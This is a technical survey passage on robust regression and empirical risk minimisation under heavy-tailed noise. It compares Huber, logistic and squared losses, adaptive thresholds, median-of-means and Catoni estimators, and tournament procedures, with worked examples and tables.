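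The error bound is still max(r_M, r_Q) up to a constant. The radius r_Q still depends only on the class and the inputs, while r_M now measures the fluctuations of ℓ′(ξ)(f − f*)(X). The theorem does not require Y to have finite moments beyond the second.

### Three losses on the same regression

Mendelson compares the squared, logistic and Huber losses on linear functions of d uncorrelated sub-Gaussian inputs with variance 1. The noise is symmetric and independent of the inputs, so all three losses have the same f*. Each bound on the distance between f̂ and f* contains the factor

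√(d/N) · (1 + √(ln(1/δ)/d)),

which is the right order for least squares with normal noise of variance 1. The table gives the other factor.

| Loss | Remaining factor in the bound, up to constants |
|---|---|
| Squared | (E ξ⁴)^(1/4) · max{(Nδ)^(−1/4), 1} |
| Logistic | exp(c₁σ) |
| Huber, γ proportional to σ | σ |

The factor for the squared loss comes from the finite fourth moment. The multiplier term exceeds β times its usual size with probability about 2/(β⁴N), and setting this probability equal to δ gives β of order (Nδ)^(−1/4). For N = 1,000, the factor is 1 at δ = 0.001 and about 5.6 at δ = 10⁻⁶. With d = 10, the common factor grows by only about 20% over the same range of δ.

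For the Huber loss, |ℓ′(ξ)| never exceeds γ, so contraction can replace the noise with random signs multiplied by γ. Because the inputs are sub-Gaussian, the resulting bound depends on δ only through ln(1/δ). It needs only a finite variance and matches the rate for normal noise at every noise level. Mendelson's preprint also covers linear functions whose coefficients have a bounded sum of absolute values, and the Huber loss again reaches the best rate for normal noise.

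These are upper bounds with unspecified constants, which depend on how sub-Gaussian the inputs are. They hold outside an event of probability 2exp(−cN) and require N to exceed a multiple of d. The bounds are the same in both versions of the paper, but the journal version adds that this multiple depends on the noise level for the logistic loss. Upper bounds alone cannot prove that the squared loss does worse. The lower bound of Lecué and Mendelson proves it for noise with finite variance only.

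The exponential factor for the logistic loss should be interpreted with care. The curvature of this loss is 0.5 at zero, 0.013 at 5 and 0.00009 at 10, so the quadratic term almost vanishes for noise of size 10. Whether this matters depends on how much of the noise lies near zero. By the large-sample variance formula, the logistic loss needs only about 37% more observations than least squares for the same precision when the noise is normal with σ = 10.

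Now let the noise be 10 or −10 with equal probability, and fit a constant whose true value is 0. A typical sample of 1,000 might have 516 observations at 10 and 484 at −10. Their mean is 0.32, but the logistic fit solves 516 tanh((10 − c)/2) = 484 tanh((10 + c)/2), which gives c ≈ 6.6. A bound that uses only σ must hold in both cases.

When the noise is very small, the logistic loss has the opposite problem. With σ = 0.01, an error 50 times the noise level is only 0.5, where the loss is almost quadratic, so outliers have nearly as much influence as under least squares. Mendelson's bound does not shrink with σ in this range, and he describes the good result at σ ≈ 1 as a coincidence of the loss's built-in scale.

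The choice of loss also matters on real data with heavy tails. *Robustness of OLS to sample removals* (2025) used a greedy search on six datasets to find points whose removal reverses the sign of a fitted coefficient. The search had to remove considerably more points with the Huber loss (γ = 1) than with least squares. On light-tailed simulated data, the Huber loss had no such advantage. The comparison is approximate because a greedy search may not find the smallest set of points.

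### Thresholds that are too small or too large

The noise of ±10 also shows what goes wrong when γ is too small. With γ = 1, every observation initially pulls on the fit with strength 1, so the majority at 10 draws it upwards until the pulls balance at c ≈ 9.06. With γ = 20, all residuals lie in the quadratic part and the fit is the mean, 0.32. A small γ is much less dangerous if the noise often falls near zero, as normal and Student noise does.

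If γ is too large, the loss treats points with large errors as least squares does. At γ = 100σ, a single point can influence the fit 100 times as much as one with an error of σ. The contraction argument gives an error bound proportional to γ, so Mendelson sets γ near σ.

That argument is pessimistic, however, because it charges for every point as though its slope were γ. For a constant fit, Bernstein's inequality for averages of bounded variables gives a finer estimate. After clipping at ±γ, the noise still has variance at most σ², so its average fluctuates by at most the order of

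σ √(ln(1/δ)/N) + γ ln(1/δ)/N.

The second term stays below the first as long as γ is at most σ√(N/ln(1/δ)). For N = 1,000 and δ = 10⁻⁶, this is about 8.5σ. Under symmetric noise, a wide range of thresholds is therefore acceptable, and the range grows with the sample size. Under skewed noise, the top of the range is better.

### Skewed noise changes the target

The main objection to robust losses is that under skewed noise f* can differ from one loss to another, as Mendelson warns. *Enveloped Huber Regression* (2020) calls the value that minimises the expected Huber loss "Huber's ρ-mean". One can treat this value as the quantity of interest and assume that it depends linearly on the inputs. But it cannot replace the mean when one needs the expected value, as in Hampel's example of incomes.

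A Pareto variable makes the size of this bias easy to compute. Let Y be at least 1, with P(Y > t) = t⁻³ for t ≥ 1. It has tail index 3, mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.87. For γ above about 0.4, only the upper tail reaches the linear part of the Huber loss, and the best constant c satisfies

c = 1.5 − 1/(2(c + γ)²).

At γ = 1 the solution is √2, which is 0.086 below the mean, and more data does not remove this gap. As γ grows, the gap shrinks roughly like 1/(2γ²), but the far points regain some of their influence. The next table compares γ = 1 with a threshold of σ√(N/5), which corresponds to δ ≈ 0.007. The random errors are standard deviations from the large-sample formula.

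| N | Bias, γ = 1 | Random error, γ = 1 | Growing γ | Bias, growing γ | Random error, growing γ | Random error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.086 | 0.045 | 3.9 | 0.017 | 0.066 | 0.087 |
| 10,000 | 0.086 | 0.0045 | 39 | 0.0003 | 0.0084 | 0.0087 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.086 | 0.00045 | 387 | 0.000003 | 0.00086 | 0.00087 |

With a fixed threshold, the bias is already larger than the random error at N = 100 and makes up almost all of the error at N = 10,000, whereas with the growing threshold it is always smaller than the random error. In large samples, the growing threshold hardly improves on the typical error of the sample mean, and its advantage lies in rare samples. For N = 1,000, the single-large-term principle implies that the sample mean is too high by about 1.0 or more with probability δ = 10⁻⁶. A Huber fit with γ ≈ 7.4 is too high by 0.2 or more with about the same probability.

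In regression, the bias from skewness affects only the intercept if the noise is independent of the inputs and the model has an intercept. It also affects the slopes when the spread of the noise depends on the inputs. For example, suppose the noise is Y − 1.5 at X = 0 and 2(Y − 1.5) at X = 1, where Y is the Pareto variable above. With γ = 1, the Huber fit is 0.086 too low at X = 0 and 0.29 too low at X = 1, so the slope is too small by 0.20 at every sample size.

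### Adaptive Huber regression

Sun, Zhou and Fan (2017), in *Adaptive Huber Regression*, let the threshold grow with the sample size for this reason. They assume that the noise has mean zero at every input and a finite moment of some order p above 1. The noise may be skewed, and its spread may vary with the inputs. They object that earlier work on Huber regression fixed γ to give 95% efficiency under normal noise, which makes the estimate inconsistent when the noise is asymmetric.

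Their bound on the bias is a constant times E|ξ|^p / γ^(p−1). For a constant fit and p = 2, this follows because clipping removes only the part of |ξ| above γ, and |ξ| − γ is never larger than ξ²/(4γ). The mean of the clipped noise is therefore at most σ²/(4γ) from zero. With γ = σ√(N/ln(1/δ)), this bound has the same order as the fluctuation.

For general p, write m for the smaller of p and 2. Sun and colleagues set

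γ = τ₀ (N/u)^(1/m),

where τ₀ is at least the scale of the noise and u controls the failure probability. The distance between the fitted and true coefficients is then at most a constant times

τ₀ √d (u/N)^(1 − 1/m),

with probability at least 1 − (2d + 1)e^(−u). The theorem treats the inputs as fixed and bounded and needs N to be of order d²u, although for random inputs Sun and colleagues relax this to d + u.

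When the noise has finite variance, the error shrinks like N^(−1/2), and higher moments do not improve the exponent. When p = 1.5, it shrinks only like N^(−1/3), as the error of a sample mean does. Sun and colleagues also prove that, for any estimator, some noise distribution with the given moment causes an error of the same order in N with probability at least e^(−2u)/2. No choice of loss can therefore restore the rate N^(−1/2) for all noise with infinite variance.

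They extend the result to sparse regression by adding a penalty on the absolute values of the coefficients. The number of non-zero coefficients then replaces d, and N/ln d replaces N. *Robust Tensor Regression with Nonconvexity* (2026) applies the method to coefficients arranged in multi-dimensional arrays and finds the same slowdown when the noise has fewer than two finite moments.

A growing threshold γ has a drawback under symmetric noise. As γ increases, the Huber fit approaches least squares, and Sun and colleagues note that the two are equally efficient in large samples. For Student noise with 3 degrees of freedom, the growing threshold therefore loses the efficiency gained with γ = 1.

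Their simulations used 100 observations and 5 independent normal inputs. The table gives the distance between the fitted and true coefficients, averaged over 100 runs, with its standard deviation in brackets.

| Noise | Adaptive Huber | Least squares |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, variance 4 | 0.57 (0.19) | 0.57 (0.19) |
| Student, 1.5 degrees of freedom | 0.81 (0.65) | 1.36 (2.31) |
| Log-normal | 3.92 (3.74) | 8.53 (13.68) |

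The Huber fit does no worse than least squares under normal noise and more than halves the average error under log-normal noise. The standard deviations differ even more, as expected if a few bad samples account for much of the least-squares error. But the log-normal experiment does not test the bias, because the inputs have mean zero and are independent of the noise, so skewness leaves the best slopes unchanged.

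In a further experiment with 500 observations, Sun and colleagues varied the degrees of freedom from 1.1 to 3. The error followed the predicted curve in both 5 and 1,000 dimensions, and least squares slowly caught up as the tails became lighter.

### Choosing the threshold from the data

All these formulas contain the noise level, which is usually unknown. Mendelson sketches, without details, a way to estimate it when the Huber and squared losses share a minimiser. He first estimates the size of f(X) − Y to within constant factors for every f in the class. The function that minimises this estimate has errors of roughly the noise level, and a robust average of their squares then estimates σ².

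Sun and colleagues use the sample standard deviation of Y, multiplied by √(N/ln N) and by a constant of 0.5, 1 or 1.5. They choose the constant by cross-validation (fitting on part of the data and checking predictions on the rest). This is easy to compute, but the standard deviation of Y includes the variation that the inputs explain, and outliers can inflate it. In an appendix, they analyse a variant of Lepski's method that needs only a lower and an upper limit for σ. It compares the fits for a series of candidate noise levels and selects the smallest level whose fit agrees with those for all larger levels.

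The simplest alternative is the fixed value 1.345, which gives 95% efficiency for normal noise of variance 1. For any other noise it requires an estimate of scale, and it does not remove the bias. *Robust Inference via Multiplier Bootstrap* (2019) starts from the ideal threshold σ√(N/(d + u)), where e^(−u) is again the order of the failure probability, and solves for the threshold γ together with the coefficients. It replaces σ² with clipped squared residuals, so a single outlier cannot inflate the threshold as it inflates a standard deviation. *Distributed Adaptive Huber Regression* (2021), which fits data spread over several machines, uses the same formula with ln N in place of u.

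Bellec and Koriyama (2023), in *Error estimation and adaptive tuning for unregularized robust M-estimator*, estimate the error on new data for each scale in a given interval and choose the scale with the smallest estimate. They prove that, for normal inputs, heavy-tailed noise and a fixed ratio N/d above 1, this choice is asymptotically as good as the best scale in the interval.

For sparse regression, *An Easily Tunable Approach to Robust and Sparse High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2025) uses a running estimate of the noise's absolute moment in a penalised Huber fit. A simulation in *Two-Stage Robust Sparse Gradient Methods for Regression Under Heavy-Tailed Designs* (2026) sets the threshold for its adaptive Huber baseline at the 90th, 95th or 98th percentile of the absolute residuals. The paper compares these candidates using a robust criterion, because the ordinary mean squared error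 on held-out data is also vulnerable to heavy tails. A percentile adjusts automatically to the scale of the noise, but it clips a fixed share of the points, so γ settles at a constant as N grows and the bias under skewed noise does not vanish. The simulation does not show this bias because its noise was symmetric.

No method for choosing the threshold has become standard. *Exact Coordinate Descent for High-Dimensional Regularized Huber Regression* (2025) reports that its authors know of no practical rule for the optimal threshold. Switching to another robust estimator does not avoid the difficulty. According to *Tuning free Catoni type joint robust estimation* (2025), the parameter in Catoni's estimator is proportional to √(ln(1/δ)/N)/σ, the reciprocal of the adaptive threshold, and controls the same trade-off between bias and robustness.

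### What heavy-tailed inputs leave unsolved

A bounded slope limits ℓ′(ξ) but not the product ℓ′(ξ)(f − f*)(X), because a leverage point can still make the second factor large. A bounded slope still helps when the noise grows with the input. In the earlier example where ξ is X or −X at random, the product had tail index 1.5 under the squared loss. Under the Huber loss, its size is γ|X| for large X, which has tail index 3 and therefore finite variance. The tail is still polynomial.

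After contraction, the remaining term in Mendelson's bound is γ times the largest signed average of f − f* over the class. For linear functions, this average depends on the length of (1/N) Σᵢ εᵢXᵢ, where the εᵢ are random signs. With d = 10 and N = 1,000, that length exceeds about 0.22 with probability 10⁻⁶ if the inputs are normal. If they are independent Student variables with 3 degrees of freedom and variance 1, the length exceeded with the same probability is about 1.6, and the choice of γ does not affect it. These figures concern an upper bound, and the error can be smaller because leverage points also enlarge the quadratic term.

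*On Empirical Risk Minimization with Dependent and Heavy-Tailed Data* handles the interaction by placing its tail assumption directly on the product ℓ′(ξ)(f − f*)(X). The theorem then covers polynomial tails with an index above 2, but users have to check a condition that combines the inputs, the noise and the loss.

Other authors modify the inputs before fitting. Sun and colleagues clip every coordinate at a level ±ϖ and then apply the penalised Huber loss. *Sparse Linear Regression when Noises and Covariates are Heavy-Tailed* (2024) uses the same two steps. When s coefficients are non-zero and both the inputs and the noise have finite fourth moments, Sun and colleagues obtain an error of order s√(ln d/N), which is √s times larger than their rate for well-behaved inputs. The best threshold now grows only like N^(1/4).

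Clipping can turn an informative leverage point into an outlier. Suppose we add a correct observation at (1,000, 1,000) to the earlier 100 points on the line y = x. Clipping the input at 10 moves this observation to (10, 1,000). Least squares through the origin then gives a slope of 50.5, while the Huber loss with γ = 1 gives 1.10. The method in *Exact Coordinate Descent* instead multiplies both Y and the inputs by the weight min{1, b/‖X‖}, where ‖X‖ is the length of the input vector and b is a constant. With b = 10, this moves the point to (10, 10) and the slope stays at 1, although the point loses most of its information.

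Clipping did improve predictions when Sun and colleagues predicted the level of the protein keratin 19 in 59 cancer cell lines from 17,924 gene-expression measurements. The mean absolute error was 7.64 for the lasso (squared loss with an absolute-value penalty), 6.74 for the adaptive Huber fit and 5.76 when they also clipped the inputs. The lasso selected 42 genes but not the one that encodes keratin 19, which both Huber fits selected. A study of one protein in 59 samples is only limited evidence for the method.

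Mendelson argues that no choice of loss can give ERM the best dependence on δ when the class itself is heavy-tailed, and he calls this "a fact of life and not an artifact" of his proof. He suggests instead a procedure he developed with Lugosi, which keeps the squared loss but does not select the function with the smallest average loss on the sample.

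## Keeping the squared loss but replacing the average, 2011–2025

Mendelson's recommended procedure belongs to a line of work that keeps the squared loss, and therefore the target f*, but replaces the sample average. The risk of a function is an expected value, which can be estimated in ways other than averaging. Some of these estimators do almost as well on heavy-tailed data as the average does on normal data, even at very small failure probabilities. The hard part is using them to choose among infinitely many functions.

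### Two steadier averages

The median of means splits the N draws into K blocks of equal size, averages each block and takes the median of the K averages. Nemirovsky and Yudin proposed it in 1983, and two groups of computer scientists later arrived at it independently.

The sample 2, 0, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 90, 2 has a mean of 11.3. Three blocks of three, in the order given, have means 1, 2 and 31, so the median of means is 2. If the 90 were 900, the mean would rise to 101.3 and the median of means would stay at 2. Other ways of forming the three blocks give a median of means between 1.33 and 2.33.

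We cannot tell from nine draws whether 2 or 11.3 is closer to the true mean. In larger samples, averaging within blocks keeps the estimate close to the mean even when the distribution is skewed. The earlier distribution, for example, takes the value 100 one time in ten and 0 otherwise. If we split 1,000 draws from it into seven blocks, each block contains about 14 values of 100, and the block means scatter around the true mean of 10.

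The error bound takes only a few steps. If the draws have variance σ², a block mean has variance Kσ²/N. By Chebyshev's inequality, it is off by more than 2eσ√(K/N) with probability at most 1/(4e²), or about 0.03. The median can be that far off only if at least half of the blocks are. There are at most 2^K ways to choose those blocks, and each choice has probability at most (2e)^(−K), so the total is at most e^(−K). Setting K to ln(1/δ), rounded up, and allowing for blocks of unequal size gives the bound that Lugosi and Mendelson (2016), in *Risk minimization by median-of-means tournaments*, state for every distribution with finite variance. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most

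2√2 e σ √((1 + ln(1/δ))/N).

Catoni, whose lower bound for the sample mean appeared earlier, proposed an alternative in the same paper. His estimate is the number θ that solves

Σᵢ ψ(α(Yᵢ − θ)) = 0,

where, in the version closest to the sample mean, ψ(x) = ln(1 + x + x²/2) for x ≥ 0 and ψ(−x) = −ψ(x). Near zero ψ(x) is almost equal to x, so ordinary draws count as they do in the mean. Far out it grows only logarithmically. The logarithm makes the proof work, because exp(ψ(x)) is never larger than 1 + x + x²/2. The expectation of exp(ψ(α(Y − θ))) is therefore finite whenever Y has a finite variance, and Markov's inequality then gives an exponential bound without any assumption of light tails. If the variance is at most v and N > 2 ln(2/δ), a suitable α of order √(ln(1/δ)/(Nv)) gives an error of at most

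√(2v ln(2/δ)/(N − 2 ln(2/δ)))

with probability at least 1 − δ.

When only one of 1,000 draws from the earlier variable with values 0 and ±1,000 is non-zero, the sample mean is off by 1. Catoni's estimate with δ = 0.001 is off by 0.07, and the median of means is exactly 0.

The next table compares the guarantees for 1,000 draws with variance 1. The last column is the actual error of the sample mean on normal data.

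| Failure probability δ | Sample mean (Chebyshev) | Median of means | Catoni | Sample mean, normal data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 0.001 | 1.0 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 0.000001 | 32 | 0.94 | 0.17 | 0.15 |

At δ = 0.1, replacing the average gains little, and the guarantee for the median of means is worse than Chebyshev's until δ falls to about 0.002. This is partly because the guarantee has a loose constant, but the estimator can also be less precise. On normal data, the median of many block means needs about 57% more observations than the sample mean for the same precision.

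Catoni's estimator has better constants but needs more information. Its α depends on δ and on a bound for the variance, whereas the number of blocks depends only on δ. Choosing α = √(2/(Nv)) removes the dependence on δ, but the error then grows like ln(1/δ) instead of √ln(1/δ). When the variance is unknown, Catoni uses Lepski's method, but he notes that a confidence interval then can't be computed from the data. *Berry-Esseen Bounds and Moderate Deviations for Catoni-Type Robust Estimation* (2026) points out that skewness also introduces a bias. The bias is at most about αv, so it shrinks as N grows.

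### Minimising a robust estimate of the risk

Brownlees and colleagues used Catoni's estimator to estimate the risk of every function in the class, then chose the function with the smallest estimate. Its excess risk is at most twice the largest estimation error over the class. For a finite class, adding up the failure probabilities of the individual estimates gives a high-probability bound on that error. In the earlier example of choosing 10 variables out of 100, Catoni's bound on the error in each average is 0.27, close to the 0.25 for normal data.

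Infinite classes require chaining, which approximates each function by a sequence of functions from increasingly fine finite sets and adds up the errors of the steps. Brownlees and colleagues assume throughout a known bound on the variances of the losses. For regression with the absolute loss, they also need bounded functions and a known bound on E Y² to obtain an excess risk of order 1/√N. For the squared loss, they need a bound on E Y⁴, and their result still contains a term in 1/(Nδ), which is harmless only while δ stays above about 1/N. Lugosi and Mendelson object that these bounds are far from the best rate for the squared loss, which is d/N in linear regression.

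The result for clustering is a clearer advance. The goal of k-means clustering is to find k centres that minimise the expected distance from a random point to the nearest centre. Telgarsky and Dasgupta had bounded the excess for ordinary clustering by N^(−1/2+2/p) when p moments are finite, which does not shrink as N grows when p = 4. Brownlees and colleagues minimise Catoni's estimate instead and get a bound of order 1/√N with only a finite second moment, although they need known bounds on that moment and on how far the centres lie from the origin.

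They also ran simulations with 1,000 repetitions. The regressions had five correlated normal inputs and Pareto noise, and the clustering data came from four groups with Pareto scatter. The table shows how much larger the ordinary method's excess risk was than the Catoni version's with 500 observations.

| Tail index | Least squares | Ordinary k-means |
|---|---|---|
| 2.01 | 223% | 6,279% |
| 3.01 | 53% | 299% |
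| 4.01 | 16% | 20% |
| 6.01 | 2% | 3% |

The largest gains in regression occur where the theorem does not apply, because E Y⁴ is infinite for any tail index up to 4.

In *Empirical Risk Minimization for Losses without Variance* (2023), Fang, Li and Samorodnitsky extended the method to losses assumed only to have a finite moment of some order p between 1 and 2. They replaced x²/2 in the bounds on ψ with a constant times |x|^p. The error of the estimate is then of order (ln(1/δ)/N)^((p−1)/p), which has the same exponent of N as the sample mean's error but depends on 1/δ only through its logarithm. This covers the squared loss under Student noise with 3 degrees of freedom, where p can be anything below 1.5 and the rate is close to N^(−1/3).

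Minimising Catoni's estimate is computationally harder than least squares. Fang and colleagues show that the gradient of the estimate is a weighted average of the gradients of the individual losses, with weight proportional to ψ′(α(loss − estimated risk)). For the squared loss and a large residual t, this weight falls like 1/t² while the slope of the loss grows like t, so an outlier's contribution to the gradient falls like 1/t. Minimising the estimate therefore resembles fitting with a redescending loss, and the search can end in a poor local minimum. Fang and colleagues prove convergence only to a local optimum, but in their experiments the method did better than averaging truncated losses.

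### Comparing functions in pairs

The rate N^(−1/3) under Student noise is slow because the method has to estimate the whole risk, including E ξ², which cancels when least squares compares two functions. Minimising a median of means has the same weakness because the medians for two functions may come from different blocks, in which case ξ² does not cancel. Lugosi and Mendelson avoid this by estimating the difference in risk between two functions directly.

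They compare functions in a "tournament". For each pair, they compute the average difference in loss on every block, and the function with the lower average loss on more than half of the blocks wins the match. For example, the nine observations at 0 and one at 100 can be split into five blocks of two to compare the constants 0 and 10. On the four blocks without the outlier, the constant 0 has the lower average loss by 100. On the fifth, the constant 10 has the lower average loss by 900. Least squares would choose 10 over 0 because 10 has the lower average loss over the whole sample, but 0 wins the match by four blocks to one.

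If 100 really occurs one time in ten, 10 is the right answer, and the blocks were too small to show it. With 1,000 draws in seven blocks, a typical block contains 14 values of 100, and 10 wins every block with at least eight.

The full procedure splits the sample into three parts. It uses the first part to estimate the distances between functions, and cancels matches between functions that are too close to tell apart. It plays the remaining matches on the second part and keeps every function that has not lost. With high probability, f* is among them and all the others are near it. A final round on the third part selects a function with small excess risk. This round is unnecessary when the noise is independent of the inputs, because excess risk then equals squared distance from f*.

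The split into quadratic and multiplier terms explains the choice of block size. Suppose f is at distance r from f*, and the noise is independent with variance σ². On a block of m points, the quadratic term is usually at least a constant times r², while the multiplier term fluctuates by about σr/√m. So f* wins most blocks once m is a large enough multiple of σ²/r². A sample of N points then gives a number of blocks proportional to Nr²/σ², and the probability that f* loses half of them falls exponentially with that number.

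For a convex class, the theorem assumes that (E Z⁴)^(1/4) is at most a fixed multiple of the root mean square of Z, both for differences Z = f(X) − h(X) and for errors Z = f(X) − Y. It also needs a known upper bound σ on the noise level. For any r above a critical radius, the selected function is within a constant times r of f*, and its excess risk is at most a constant times r², with probability at least

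1 − exp(−c N min{1, r²/σ²}).

No procedure can have a failure probability of smaller order in the exponent, even for normal noise. In linear regression, solving for the error at a given δ, no smaller than about e^(−cN), gives a squared error of order

σ² (d + ln(1/δ))/N,

compared with σ²d/(Nδ) for least squares. With d = 10, N = 1,000, σ = 1 and δ = 0.001, these expressions are 0.017 and 10, leaving out constants. When the noise is independent, finite variance is enough for it, and the functions need only a moment of some order above 2. Inputs and noise with a Student distribution with 3 degrees of freedom therefore qualify.

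### Gaussian sample sizes for heavy-tailed problems

The critical radius in the tournament theorem depends on Rademacher averages of the class, which can be large when the inputs have heavy tails. Bartl and Mendelson (2025), in *Do we really need the Rademacher complexities?*, showed that another procedure can do without them. They replace the functions' values by jointly normal variables with the same variances and covariances. This is the Gaussian process to which the signed sums, divided by √N, converge as N grows. Their critical radius is the smallest r at which the expected largest value of that process, over differences of length at most r, is no more than

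κ √N · r · min{1, r/σ},

where κ here is a fixed constant. Above this radius the tournament guarantee holds with the same form of failure probability. Heavy-tailed and normal problems with the same covariances then have the same upper bound on the sample size they need.

Bartl and Mendelson's proof modifies the classical chaining argument, which relies on the sample average having sub-Gaussian errors at each step of the chain. This is false for heavy tails, so they estimate each step separately with a median of means or a similar estimator, at a failure probability matched to the number of steps, and add up the estimates. The sum then has errors like those of the normal process, and a tournament based on these estimates selects the function.

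The theorem keeps the convexity and fourth-moment assumptions and adds two more. One limits how many well-separated functions the class contains, which usually adds at most a logarithmic factor. The other, more demanding, is that the learner must know the root mean square distance between any two functions to within a constant factor. In linear regression, it is enough to know the covariance matrix of the inputs to that accuracy. The procedure estimates the noise level, so the learner need not know it. These assumptions are stronger than the small-ball condition alone. Fu and colleagues proved that the Gaussian width cannot replace the Rademacher average under that condition alone.

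Bartl and Mendelson illustrate the gain with linear functions of d variables whose coefficients have absolute values adding up to at most 1. For a fixed accuracy and noise level, their bound requires a sample of order ln(ed). For some inputs that satisfy the assumptions, bounds based on Rademacher averages require at least order d^(1/4). Ignoring constants, both expressions are about 10 when d = 10,000. The difference becomes large only in much higher dimensions, such as d = 10¹², where they are about 29 and 1,000.

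It is still unknown whether the information about distances is necessary, or exactly how large a sample is needed. The known lower bounds on the sample size do not always match the new upper bound, even in fully Gaussian problems. The procedure is a theoretical device, and Bartl and Mendelson describe it as neither intuitive nor "feasible from a computational perspective".

### A version that a computer can run

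The original tournament is no more practical, since it requires a match between every pair in an infinite class. In *Robust machine learning by median-of-means*, Lecué and Lerasle (2017) call such estimators "totally impossible" to build and propose a simpler rule. For each f, the rule finds the rival g that beats it by the largest margin, then chooses the f for which this margin is smallest. The margin is the median, over K blocks of data, of the average difference in loss. With K = 1, the rule is ERM.

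Gradient steps can approximate the solution. At each step, the algorithm finds the block where the difference in average loss between the current f and g is the median across blocks. It then moves f to reduce that difference and g to increase it, using only the points in that block. Lecué and Lerasle found that the algorithm works much better if it reshuffles the data into new blocks at every step, which also stops it from getting stuck at a poor local solution. Points that rarely appear in the median block are likely outliers, so the algorithm also detects outliers.

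Lecué and Lerasle tested the method on the lasso. A single corrupted record ruined the ordinary lasso fit, whereas the median-based rule tolerates corrupted records as long as there are at least eight blocks for each one. When they chose the number of blocks, K, from the data, it came out at or near 1 for clean, light-tailed samples, so the method reduces to the ordinary fit in that case. These experiments test corruption more than extreme values drawn from the distribution itself, and Lecué and Lerasle leave the convergence of their algorithms as an open problem.

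Their theorem for the exact solution assumes only the small-ball condition and finite variance of the products of noise and functions, but its constants are far from practical. The failure probability is 4 exp(−7K/9216), so a guarantee at δ = 0.001 requires about 11,000 blocks. Each block must contain at least 96 points, which means the sample must have more than a million observations.

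## How many moments least squares needs, 2016–2026

Robust procedures have large constants or need extra tuning or heavy computation, so it helps to know how much accuracy ordinary least squares loses under heavy tails. Its typical error, measured at a fixed δ such as 0.1, often shrinks with N as fast as it would under normal noise, but at a very small δ its error can be far larger than under normal noise.

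### Linear classes

For linear classes that satisfy the small-ball condition, the typical error is as small under independent noise with finite variance as under normal noise. Lecué and Mendelson (2016) give a bound of σ²d/(Nδ), which shrinks like d/N when δ is fixed, and no procedure can improve on that rate. An earlier theorem by Audibert and Catoni required the largest value of every function in the class to be at most √B times its root mean square. Lecué and Mendelson show that B is at least d, so the earlier theorem guarantees a rate of d³/N at best, and only for samples of order d⁴ or more.

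Rare, large noise makes the factor 1/δ unavoidable. Lecué and Mendelson fix N and δ first, then let the noise equal √(N/δ) or −√(N/δ) with total probability δ/N, and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 1. A sample contains a non-zero noise value with probability about δ, and the average of ξ² is then at least 1/δ. With standard normal inputs, the squared length of (1/N) Σ ξᵢXᵢ is about d/N times this average, whatever the noise values are. Once N is a large enough multiple of d, the sample covariance matrix of the inputs is close to the identity, so the error in the fitted coefficients has about the same length. The squared error is therefore at least of order d/(Nδ), with probability at least a constant times δ.

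The next table compares this noise with two fixed distributions, for d = 10 normal inputs, N = 1,000 and noise of variance 1. The Student figures are approximations based on the single-large-term principle.

| Squared error of least squares | Normal noise | Student noise, 3 degrees of freedom | Noise built for the given δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.0101 | 0.0101 | 0.0101 |
| Reached with probability of about 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 10 |
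| Reached with probability of about 0.000001 | 0.05 | 6 | 10,000 |

The first row is the same throughout because, with normal inputs, the mean squared error is σ²d/(N − d − 1) for any independent noise with mean zero and variance σ².

### Entropy and the rate for richer classes

Outside linear classes, even the typical error can require more than two moments. Han and Wellner (2018) worked out how many in *Convergence Rates of Least Squares Regression Estimators with Heavy-Tailed Errors*. They measure the size of a class by its entropy, the logarithm of the number of functions needed to approximate every member to within ε. If the entropy grows like ε^(−α) as ε shrinks, α is the entropy exponent. Functions on [0, 1] whose slope never exceeds 1 have α = 1. Functions of d inputs with m bounded derivatives have α = d/m, so smoother classes have smaller exponents.

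Suppose that the functions are bounded, α is between 0 and 2, and the noise has mean zero, is independent of the inputs and has slightly more than p finite moments. The typical distance between f̂ and f* is then at most of the order of the larger of

N^(−1/(2+α)) and N^(−1/2+1/(2p)).

These are root mean square distances, so the exponents double for the squared error. The first term is the best rate under normal noise, and the second comes from the tails. The first is at least as large as the second when p ≥ 1 + 2/α.

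For α = 1, three moments give N^(−1/3), the rate for normal noise. With only two moments, the bound is N^(−1/4), and halving it takes 16 times as many observations instead of 8. For α = 1/2, the theorem requires five moments. Simpler classes need more moments because their rate under normal noise is faster, so the error from the same outliers is larger by comparison.

Both terms in the rate come from comparing the sums of the quadratic and multiplier terms over the sample. For functions at distance r from f*, the quadratic terms add up to about Nr². If the noise values were random signs, the largest sum of multiplier terms over the class would be of order √N · r^(1−α/2). Setting the two equal gives r = N^(−1/(2+α)). With p moments, the largest noise value is of order N^(1/p), and in a bounded class that one value can contribute this much to the multiplier sum. Setting N^(1/p) equal to Nr²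 gives r = N^(−1/2+1/(2p)).

The difficult part of the proof is to show that nothing worse happens when many moderately large values combine. Han and Wellner split the noise into layers. At level t, only the points with |ξᵢ| > t matter, and each counts equally, with a random sign. If the noise is independent of the inputs, the inputs at these points are an ordinary random sample, just a smaller one. Let ψ(k) be a concave bound on the largest expected signed sum over k points. Adding up the layers gives

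E sup |Σᵢ ξᵢ(f − f*)(Xᵢ)| ≤ 4 ∫₀^∞ ψ(N · P(|ξ| > t)) dt,

which holds for independent, identically distributed inputs and noise, provided the functions f − f* or the noise have mean zero. The low layers contain many points and produce the usual growth with N. The high layers contain few points and produce the term N^(1/p).

The same inequality applies to the lasso. Han and Wellner show that the lasso keeps its usual prediction rate if the input coordinates are independent, d/N tends to a constant below 1, and the inputs and the noise each have slightly more than four moments. With sub-Gaussian inputs, slightly more than two noise moments are enough, and d may be much larger than N.

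### A class that lets one outlier in

The slow rate does occur for some classes. In one example, the inputs are uniform on [0, 1] and f* is zero everywhere. The class contains the zero function and the indicators of all intervals of length at least 0.01, which equal 1 on the interval and 0 elsewhere. One of the N = 10,000 observations is Y = 100, which is about as large as the largest value should be when the noise has barely two moments. The others are ordinary draws with standard deviation 1.

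Changing the prediction at a point from 0 to 1 changes its squared loss by 1 − 2Y. An interval of length 0.01 around the outlier contains about 100 points, so the total loss changes by about 100 − 200 = −100, give or take 20 for the ordinary noise. Least squares therefore selects an interval instead of the correct answer. Every interval in the class is at least √0.01 = 0.1 = N^(−1/4) from zero, whereas N^(−1/3) is about 0.046. With normal noise, the same effect would require the observations in an interval of 100 points to add up to more than 50, which is five standard deviations.

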